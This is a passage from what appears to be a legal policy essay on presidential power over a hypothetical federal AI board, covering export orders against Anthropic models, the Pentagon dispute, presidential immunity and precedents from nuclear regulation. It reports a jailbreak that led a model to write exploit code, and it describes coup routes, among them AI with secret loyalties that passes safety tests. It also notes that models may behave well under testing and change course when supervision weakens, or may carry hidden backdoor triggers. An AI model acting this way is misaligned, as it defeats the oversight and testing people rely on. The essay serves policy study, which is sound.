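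Licensing decisions are easier to protect from presidential pressure. When an agency decides a case through a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act bars interested outsiders from lobbying the decision-makers in private. In 1993 a federal appeals court applied this ban to the President and his staff, in a case about a committee that could grant exemptions from the Endangered Species Act. Congress could require the same kind of hearing before the board granted or revoked a developer's license.

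### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

No AI board exists yet, so the clearest examples of presidential direction involve companies. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Lutnick's order came three days later.

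The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

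Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models had a basis in what was publicly known about their offensive abilities.

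Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding too narrow to justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The company later tested the Amazon method on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it. The government published no evidence. Wilf-Townsend, who favors private auditors partly for this reason, notes that a large group of cybersecurity experts objected to the order within days.

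The legal basis was also new. Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology and had concluded in three advisory opinions that remote access to software is not an export. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was still before Congress. The department often sends companies private letters of this kind about chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but none had been this broad.

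A company that receives such a letter has few ways to resist. Congress exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a challenger must usually argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, which has employees in Canada, sued on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers.

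On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and more than 100 US companies and agencies regained access. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying this followed an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". The restrictions had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

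The same day, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and a large allocation of computing power. Much of this extended existing cooperation, and the company presented it as voluntary, but the government had just shut down its best products with one letter. A request was enough for OpenAI, which the government asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Mayer Brown, without naming OpenAI, describes what appears to be the same release and says the developer agreed, calling the limit a "short-term step".

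Commerce could still block a model that an independent licensing board had approved, unless Congress exempted licensed models from such orders.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, resembles the one over the example board. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

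Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never claim a veto over the military. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

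After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using the company's technology. In the order, which he posted on social media, he wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Defense Department then formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, its first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

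Two courts became involved because the department used two statutes. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one applies to purchasing across the federal government, and challenges to its use go straight to the D.C. Circuit. The other is a narrower defense statute, and Anthropic challenged its use before Judge Rita Lin in California.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Anthropic had no access to its models once they were running in national security systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security. She accepted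 that the department may choose its suppliers and rejected a separation-of-powers claim.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

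The two statutes partly explain the different results. The defense statute concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", whereas the wider one covers manipulation by "any person". MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the D.C. Circuit the designations were separate actions. But the judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin has the better evidence on the sweeping measures, since a department that feared sabotage would be unlikely to keep negotiating to buy the product. Katsas is more persuasive in arguing that the military may refuse a model whose supplier limits its use, although it could have done so without a designation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the department's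 action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because that court has reversed several earlier panels that sided with the executive. For now, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for the department.

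Anthropic refused the armed forces much as the five board members refuse the President, but Anthropic had a stronger legal position. A company has free speech and due process rights against the government, and Anthropic kept its model weights even after it lost the armed forces as a customer. A federal board would hold the weights on the government's behalf, and it has no First Amendment right to disagree with the President.

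### The Defense Production Act

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. This 1950 law lets the President require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defense and fill them before other orders. He can also use it to finance new production and arrange cooperation between competitors that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

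The Act could let a President assemble much of an AGI project without a new agency. He could put the government first in line for chips, power equipment and computing time, pay several developers to work on one training run, and let them share plans. Congress would have to provide the money, but it would not have to vote to create a board. If the example board already existed and refused to release its model's weights, he could order a comparable model from a private developer.

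It is less clear that the Act would let him dictate how a model behaves. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company must generally accept priority orders for things it normally supplies, but it may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are among those terms, and that a retrained Claude would be a product it does not sell. The government could answer that it wants the same model under a different contract. Courts have rarely decided such questions, and an AI developer might not want to litigate them during a war.

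The Act also gives the President no general power to take over a company. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. A President who wanted permanent possession of a developer's weights would need other legal authority and probably have to pay for them.

### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

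The FTC, once the model for an independent AI regulator, is now investigating frontier developers under commissioners whom the President can fire. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry that began in the summer. According to CBS News, the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

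The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it does not need a new AI law. It has not had to show that either company did anything wrong. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a court to enforce it. But even an investigation that ends without a penalty can be expensive. Anthropic has warned that this one could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

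Trump chose the FTC's chair, and Executive Order 14215 requires the chair to consult White House offices regularly. The public does not know whether anyone at the White House asked for the investigation, saw the demands in advance or influenced the choice of companies. The safety incidents are reason enough for a consumer agency to ask questions, and the subpoena to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that the administration is simply punishing Anthropic.

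Still, Anthropic faced the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the FTC within about eight months, much like the out-of-favor business Gorsuch imagined in *Slaughter*. If the White House did direct the FTC's inquiry, outsiders might never find out, because it could phone the chair without publishing an order. The two Democrats Trump fired in 2025 would have been the commissioners most likely to object publicly.

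## Presidential immunity and unlawful orders to an AGI project

A President who wanted the model weights for a military operation could probably defend his order as lawful, even if the board members thought it reckless. An order to use the models against his political opponents would be much harder to defend. Until recently, a President who gave such an order risked prison after leaving office. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), two years before *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court greatly reduced that risk by granting former Presidents immunity from criminal prosecution for their official acts.

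### Core, official and unofficial acts

In August 2023 a federal grand jury indicted Donald Trump on four counts for trying to overturn the result of the 2020 election. No former President had ever faced charges for what he did in office. Trump claimed immunity for everything within his official responsibilities, and two lower courts held that he had none. On July 1, 2024, Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six Justices on most points, sorted a President's acts into three groups:

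1. For using the core powers that the Constitution gives the President alone, such as the power to pardon, a former President has absolute immunity. Congress cannot regulate these powers, so it cannot make their use a crime, and courts cannot examine how a President used them.
2. For other official acts, he has at least presumptive immunity. To overcome it, prosecutors must show that charging him would carry no risk of interfering with the executive branch's powers or work. Roberts did not decide whether this immunity might be absolute too.
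3. For unofficial acts, he has no immunity.

An act is official if it is "not manifestly or palpably beyond" the President's authority. Judges may not consider his motives when deciding whether an act is official, because anyone could then challenge a routine decision in court by alleging a bad purpose. They also may not call an act unofficial merely because it allegedly broke a law that applies to everyone.

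Roberts classified only part of Trump's conduct. He treated Trump's discussions with Justice Department officials as an exercise of core presidential powers, because the executive branch alone decides which crimes to investigate and prosecute. He thought Trump was at least presumptively immune for pressing the Vice President to reject electoral votes. He sent the rest back to the trial judge, including Trump's speech to supporters on January 6, 2021, and the plan to submit false slates of electors. Justice Barrett, who joined most of the opinion, would have called that plan private, since a President has no legal role in choosing electors. The case never went to trial because prosecutors dropped it after Trump won the 2024 election.

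### Removal as a core power

Roberts took the idea of exclusive powers from Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown*, the steel mills case. Jackson thought Congress could not limit a few presidential powers, which he called "conclusive and preclusive", and he gave the removal of officials in executive agencies as an example. Roberts also cited *Myers* and *Seila Law*. Prosecutors therefore could not charge Trump for threatening to replace the acting Attorney General, who had resisted his requests to investigate supposed election fraud. The indictment called the proposed investigations shams, but Roberts held that an improper purpose did not remove the immunity.

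In 2024 this immunity might not have covered firing the example board's members, because *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law and a removal power that Congress may restrict is not exclusive. Now that a President can remove such members at will, firing them is very probably a core act that cannot be prosecuted. If the board had the Fed's protection, a President who fired its members could probably claim only presumptive immunity.

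Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in her dissent that a President's power to do something does not settle how he may do it. A President may dismiss an Attorney General, but she asked whether he may do so by poisoning him. A letter dismissing the board members breaks no criminal law, so her objection would matter only if the President tried to get rid of them by violence or threats.

### Fear of prosecution

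Roberts justified immunity mainly by arguing that a President who fears prosecution will not act decisively. He built on *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), in which a former Air Force employee sued Richard Nixon over the loss of his job. The Court held that nobody could sue a former President for damages over official acts, because worry about lawsuits might make Presidents too cautious. Roberts reasoned that the threat of prison is a stronger deterrent than the threat of damages, so it might lead a President to abandon a policy he thought was in the public interest.

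He also predicted that without immunity each President would prosecute the last. Critics accuse almost every President of failing to enforce some law on drugs, guns or immigration, and a determined prosecutor could try to charge that failure as a conspiracy. Delahunty and Yoo, in *The Presidential Immunity Decision*, call the ruling one of the Court's most resounding defenses of executive power but accept that it may shield a future President who commits crimes.

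Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, started with the text of the Constitution, which gives members of Congress a limited immunity for what they say in debates but has no such clause for Presidents. It also provides that an official whom the Senate convicts after impeachment remains "subject to Indictment". In Federalist 69, Hamilton contrasted the President, who could face prosecution, with the British king, who could not. Gerald Ford's 1974 pardon of Nixon made sense only if Nixon could otherwise have faced charges.

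Sotomayor answered the argument about decisiveness by saying that every earlier President had believed he could face prosecution and had governed boldly anyway. Anyone can file a civil suit, but a criminal case needs a prosecutor, a grand jury and proof beyond reasonable doubt. She also thought the presumptive immunity was effectively absolute, since almost any prosecution would pose some danger of intrusion on the executive branch. She wrote that a President who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to assassinate a rival would be immune.

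Roberts dismissed such cases as "extreme hypotheticals" and replied that past practice proved nothing, because no prosecutor had ever tested it. Sotomayor's historical argument is stronger, and *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026) also finds no basis for the immunity in the Constitution's text. But Roberts's fear of revenge prosecutions is reasonable, and Barrett offered a less drastic way to address it. She agreed that a President cannot be prosecuted for exercising core powers. For most other official acts, she would ask first whether the criminal statute covers what the President did, and then whether applying it would intrude on his constitutional authority. He could appeal the court's answers before trial.

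### The limit on evidence

One part of the opinion had only five votes because Barrett refused to join it. That part bars prosecutors from using testimony or private records of the President or his advisers to probe an official act for which he is immune, even when the charge concerns an unofficial act. Roberts feared that jurors would otherwise judge the President's policies instead of the crime.

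Barrett used bribery as a counterexample, because a jury cannot understand a charge that a President took money for an official act unless it hears about both the money and the act. She would have relied on the ordinary rules of evidence, which let a judge exclude anything unfairly prejudicial. Roberts replied in a footnote that prosecutors could still use the public record to show that the President performed the act, and could also show what he received for it.

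His reply works for a signed pardon, which anyone can read, but poorly for a secret instruction to an AGI project, where the only evidence might be a classified memo and the memories of those present.

### An order to use the models against opponents

Suppose that, a year before an election, the President orders the example board to use its models to break into the opposing party's computers and read party leaders' messages. Five members refuse, and he fires them. The remaining two approve the operation, the manager of the computing site starts it, and a White House aide passes the messages to the President's campaign.

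The President is almost certainly immune from prosecution for firing the members. Proof that he fired them in order to commit a crime would not remove that immunity, because his motive does not affect it.

The President's immunity for the order itself is arguable. He would probably say that he was looking for crimes or foreign interference. If he gave the order through the Attorney General as part of a criminal investigation, it would resemble the discussions that Roberts placed within the President's core powers, even if the investigation was a sham. If he gave it directly to the board, a court would probably treat it as an official act with presumptive immunity. Prosecutors could answer that a President has no constitutional role in a rival party's campaign, so punishing him would take no power away from the office. Roberts left room for a similar argument about the Vice President's part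 in counting electoral votes, but no court ever ruled on it.

Prosecutors would have their best chance with the campaign's use of the messages, because a President can act unofficially as a candidate. They could try to prove that the campaign had the messages and that the President knew it did. But the limit on evidence might stop them from asking his advisers about the order that produced the messages. They would also have to wait until he left office, because the Justice Department's position is that a sitting President cannot be prosecuted. He could then appeal any ruling against his immunity before trial.

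The ruling gives this immunity only to Presidents. Prosecutors could charge the two board members, the manager and the aide with unlawful hacking, or with conspiracy against rights, one of the charges in Trump's indictment. Obeying the President would not excuse a plainly illegal act. But the federal hacking statute exempts "lawfully authorized" investigations and intelligence work, and jurors might hesitate to convict officials who had relied on a written opinion from the Justice Department. The Attorney General could supply that opinion, and Executive Order 14215 makes the Attorney General's legal views controlling for federal employees.

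Pardons further weaken the threat of prosecution for subordinates. A President can pardon anyone for a federal crime already committed, even before charges are filed, as Ford did for Nixon. In December 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six officials over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret scheme to sell arms to Iran and fund rebels in Nicaragua. They included former Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, whose trial was about to begin. A President cannot pardon future crimes, but he can let the manager know that a pardon will follow.

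Granting the pardon would be an exercise of a core presidential power, so prosecutors could hardly charge the President for using it to reward obedience. They might be able to charge him for selling a pardon. Sotomayor thought he would be immune even if he took a bribe, while Roberts and Barrett thought a bribery prosecution could go ahead. A pardon does not cover state crimes, and hacking is also a crime under state law. A state prosecutor could therefore charge the manager, who would probably ask a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that federal law authorized what he did.

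### What immunity leaves in place

Immunity does not make the President's order lawful. The five members had the right to refuse it, and so does every engineer under them. A court can also stop people from carrying it out. In *Youngstown*, the steel companies won an injunction against the Commerce Secretary, who was running the mills, and did not need one against President Truman. Chief Justice Roberts cited the case in the immunity ruling as an example of courts holding that a President had exceeded his authority. The opposing party could likewise sue the two remaining board members and the manager, if it found out about the operation in time.

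Congress can still impeach the President, and a pardon cannot prevent that. The House can impeach by a simple majority, and the Senate can convict and remove him by a two-thirds vote of the members present. Trump had argued that prosecutors could charge a former President for official acts only after the Senate had convicted him. Roberts rejected this requirement, but he did not make conviction an exception to immunity. A President removed for spying on his opponents might therefore still avoid a criminal trial.

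### Why an illegal order has needed people

According to the indictment, Trump's efforts in 2020 failed largely because other people refused to help. The acting Attorney General resisted, state officials would not change their results, and the Vice President would not reject electoral votes. Some may have acted from conscience and others from fear of prosecution, but each had reasons that Trump did not control. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials".

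*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses Sotomayor's example of the SEAL team. Human members of the team would have a legal duty to refuse an order to kill a political rival, even if the President were immune from prosecution for giving it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, has no career or freedom to lose. If its developers had trained it only to be loyal, it might obey an order that a soldier would refuse.

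People in government can check unlawful orders by leaking as well as by refusing. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, list the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib among the scandals that insiders exposed. Government AI systems would have to keep secrets, so by default they would not leak. They could also finish an operation before a judge could stop it, and the victims of an online attack might not be able to tell that their own government was responsible. At the example board, a thousand copies of a model could search the opposing party's messages in an afternoon, and the only human witnesses might be the manager and two board members.

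### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most alarming version of this argument, that one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. The paper describes three ways future AI systems could remove that need if they outperform the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

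AI could help people seize power in three ways. First, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally, so he would no longer have to persuade anyone to obey him. Second, people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties. A military robot might pass every safety test and then take part in a coup after the army deployed it. Third, a few officials could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack until they were strong enough to take over.

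An AGI project would make the third route easier because its purpose is to put the best models in one place under government control. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that AI projects share their best models with more than one group. A single national project would make both harder. They also recommend rules against misuse and audits to detect secret loyalties. A President who could fire the board could replace the people who enforce those rules.

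The argument also counts against an independent board. *AI-enabled coups* lists leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials. A seven-member board that controlled the country's most capable AI would also be a danger if nobody could easily dismiss its members, and a President's power to fire them would be one protection. On this view, the safest arrangement would require several people who answer to different authorities to approve any dangerous use of the models.

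Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so the case for taking it seriously is based on reasoning about what AI could do. A plotter would still need to control physical weapons and deal with courts, state governments and a hostile public. AI that could replace the staff of a few offices would not be enough to rule the country, but it might be enough for a smaller abuse, such as the operation against the opposing party.

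### An AI model of the President's wishes

AI could also change how a President controls the ordinary work of government, as Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argued in an October 2025 lecture. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) describes four other ways AI could expand presidential power: more frequent AI-driven crises would justify emergency powers, automated surveillance would allow the government to punish every violation of a law, personalized messages would let it flood public debate, and secret military systems would act too fast for anyone to supervise.

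The executive branch has nearly three million employees, and no President can know what most of them are doing. Officials can delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein thinks this practical limit has restrained Presidents more than the law has.

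He imagines a model trained on a President's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would run every memo and draft rule through it to check whether the President would approve. The model could supply a presidential opinion on questions the President had never considered, such as a wetlands permit or the labeling of organic food. The President could occasionally review a sample of its answers and correct it.

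According to Rozenshtein, part of this has already happened. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting office, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. The office later asked employees to list their weekly accomplishments and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download Llama and run it. Sorting email is far more limited than using a model to govern, but the government could use the same software to look for signs of disloyalty.

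Supporters of the unitary executive theory might welcome such a system. If the President should control the executive branch because the whole nation elected him, a tool that applies his preferences to every decision seems to make government more democratic. Rozenshtein considers this the theory's absurd conclusion and argues that slow, divided and sometimes stubborn officials protect people from tyranny. He still thinks AI could help government provide faster and less biased service.

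The theory may give less support to such a system than he suggests. It requires the President to be responsible for what officials do, and he can hardly be responsible for a million opinions he has never read. In practice, much of the power would pass to whoever chose the training data and the sample of answers he reviewed. A voter who disliked the decision on the wetlands permit could not tell whether the President, his staff or an error in the model had produced it. DiNapoli (2026), replying to Rozenshtein, adds that a model centered on the Oval Office could change what records the government keeps.

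### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

If no people are left who could refuse to carry out a President's illegal order, the AI itself might have to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents for high-stakes work, especially in government, to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The agents would serve their users loyally within those limits. The paper calls an agent that is loyal without any such limits an "AI henchman".

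The law currently imposes duties on people and organizations, so an AI agent cannot, strictly speaking, break it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law treat agents as actors with legal duties but not necessarily any rights. Current models can read statutes and court decisions, apply them to a planned action and ask a lawyer about hard cases, so programmers would not have to translate each rule into code, as earlier scholars assumed.

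The threat of punishment does little to deter officials who have immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is meant partly to fill that gap by preventing the illegal act. Congress could refuse to fund any government AI agent that had not passed a test of whether it follows the law. A President who fired five board members and won over the other two could then still be unable to get the models to break into the opposing party's computers.

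The hardest question is who would decide whether an order is illegal. In her immunity opinion, Justice Barrett gives the example of a federal statute that makes it a crime to conspire to murder someone abroad, with no express exception for a President who orders a hostage rescue. The underlying murder statute covers only "unlawful" killings, which Justice Department lawyers have read to exclude some military operations. An AI model that applied the conspiracy statute literally might refuse to help with a lawful rescue.

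If the model had to accept the Attorney General's reading of the law, a President could use a bad legal opinion to make it follow unlawful orders. If it relied on its own reading, the engineers who trained it could end up with a veto over an elected President. Judges would be a more legitimate choice, but they usually need a lawsuit and time to rule. A narrower rule seems more workable. The model would obey court orders, refuse acts that are illegal on any serious reading, and send doubtful cases to people. Similarly, soldiers must disobey plainly illegal orders but may presume that others are lawful.

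The narrow rule would catch an open order to hack a political party, but it might miss a request justified by a false claim that a judge had issued a warrant, or one that an aide had split into a hundred harmless-looking tasks. It would also allow abuses that are legal, and a President with a friendly Congress could legalize more of them.

A President might also argue that Congress cannot impose such a requirement, because he has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good answers but want the argument to be "airtight", because the Court is sympathetic to presidential power. Congress would have a stronger case for refusing to buy a certain kind of AI than for telling the commander in chief which orders a military system must reject. The Defense Department has already designated one company a supply-chain risk after the company insisted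 on limits to military use, so an administration might choose a more obedient model.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will keep following the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks law-following AI is legally feasible but doubts that it is technically feasible, because a model might comply during tests and stop when supervision weakens. Someone could also hide a backdoor in the model, such as a secret phrase that switches off its restrictions. Even supporters are cautious. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology "plausibly desirable".

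The example board has a more basic weakness, because anyone who controls the weights can retrain the model. A President who had replaced the five members could have their successors order the staff to remove the model's refusals. For now, engineers would still have to do the retraining, and they could refuse, tell Congress or later face prosecution. If the project's own models could do it, the President might need only the manager's cooperation.

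## What removal protection has achieved in nuclear and monetary policy

Removal protection is worth defending only if protected officials behave differently from unprotected ones. The best evidence comes from nuclear policy, where Congress once put a strategic technology under a commission whose members had removal protection, and from monetary policy, where economists can use prices to look for the effects of political pressure.

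### The Atomic Energy Commission

The closest American precedent for the example board is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress transferred control of the atomic bomb from the army to five civilians. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent, eventually to staggered five-year terms. He could remove them on the same three grounds that the example board's statute lists.

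The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned all the fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. It developed weapons, licensed private users and took over the army's stock of bombs. The example board would have similar powers over model weights.

The main difference is who decided on military use. The commission could build bombs only with the President's "express consent and direction", which he had to renew at least once a year. He could order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". A committee of military officers could also challenge the commission's decisions, and if the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy agreed with the committee, that secretary could refer the dispute to the President for a final ruling. The President also appointed the general manager, who ran the agency from day to day,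 and the commissioners could only make recommendations about removing the manager.

Congress protected the commissioners' jobs but did not give them the power that the five members of the example board are trying to use, so a President who wanted an atomic bomb did not need to fire anyone.

The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept custody of the country's atomic bombs only as long as the President wanted it to. In July 1948, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to give custody to the armed forces. The commissioners objected, and Truman sided with them. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he ordered the commission to transfer nine nuclear cores to the Air Force, and it complied.

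### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, recalled in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that he then urged his colleagues to consider a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". The commissioners asked their scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

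The General Advisory Committee (1949), led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. None of the eight members present supported a high-priority program to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Six wrote that it should never be produced, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

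On November 9 the commissioners sent Truman a memorandum, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. The chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, advised against developing the bomb. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control first, and to go ahead with the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed.

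According to the memorandum, the commission ordinarily decided for itself whether to develop new weapons, after consulting the Defense Department. This time the commissioners thought the consequences were too great to decide for themselves and wrote that the decision "is one for the President". They also wanted him to act quickly because Congress was about to act. A congressional subcommittee had just visited the Los Alamos and Berkeley laboratories and come back enthusiastic. This episode gives some support to the Supreme Court's claim in *Slaughter* that protecting officials from the President often makes them more dependent on Congress.

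On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) cited his responsibility as commander in chief and did not mention the Atomic Energy Act. He told the AEC and the Defense Department to set the scale and pace of the work together, according to *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a later memorandum by acting Defense Secretary William Foster. In July Truman asked Congress for another $260 million for new plants. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

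Truman had overruled three of the five commissioners, but he fired none of them. Lilienthal left two weeks after the decision, though *Atomic Shield*, a history of the commission by Hewlett and Duncan, says he had chosen to resign before it. Truman nominated Pike for another term later that year, and Smyth stayed until 1954.

Removal protection probably doesn't explain why the opponents spoke so freely. The scientific advisers had six-year terms but no clause limiting their dismissal, and they wrote more bluntly than the commissioners did. Truman's willingness to hear bad news may have mattered more.

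In December 1953, under another President, the AEC, by then led by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The following June, the commissioners voted four to one not to restore the clearance, with Smyth dissenting. All five were protected from removal by the President, but that protection did not make the commission tolerant of dissent among its advisers.

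The AEC is therefore a good precedent for giving civilians custody of a dangerous technology, but a poor one for letting them refuse a military order. The commission never tried to refuse one, and its statute gave it little basis to do so.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Proposals to license AI often use the NRC as a model because a company must get its approval before building a commercial reactor. The U.S. Code calls the NRC an "independent regulatory commission." It has five members, and its chairman holds that post at the President's pleasure. The 1974 statute kept the removal clause from 1946.

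On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders meant to quadruple the country's nuclear power capacity by 2050. In Executive Order 14300, he told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The orders also called for a smaller NRC staff, Gardner reported for Reuters.

Three weeks later, in June, Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat he first appointed in 2020. The White House cited the President's authority over executive officials and did not accuse Hanson of neglect or misconduct. Hanson called his dismissal illegal. In July a Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, left to spend more time with her family, so only three of the five seats were filled.

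Senators questioned the remaining commissioners that September, almost ten months before *Slaughter*. *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing* (Camacho, Portuondo and Behr, 2025) reports that the two Democrats doubted they could make the right safety decisions without risking their jobs. Matthew Marzano said the NRC would not license a reactor that failed its standards, but that it was a "possibility" he could be fired for refusing. Bradley Crowell said he could be fired "on any given day". After Trump had fired Hanson, they had little confidence in their legal protection, even though *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law and the removal clause was still in their statute.

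The chairman, David Wright, a Republican, described a meeting that spring with officials from the Department of Energy and the Department of Government Efficiency. An Energy Department lawyer had said the NRC would be expected to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already approved. Wright said that he refused and that the Energy officials accepted his answer. An official can evidently resist pressure without secure tenure. But Wright was rejecting a general principle, which is easier than rejecting a particular reactor that the White House wants.

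Trump nominated Ho Nieh, a nuclear industry executive, for Hanson's seat. *NRC nominee vows to promote safety, independence* (Portuondo, 2025) reports that Nieh promised to uphold the agency's independence. By May 2026 he was chairman, and the commission had five members again.

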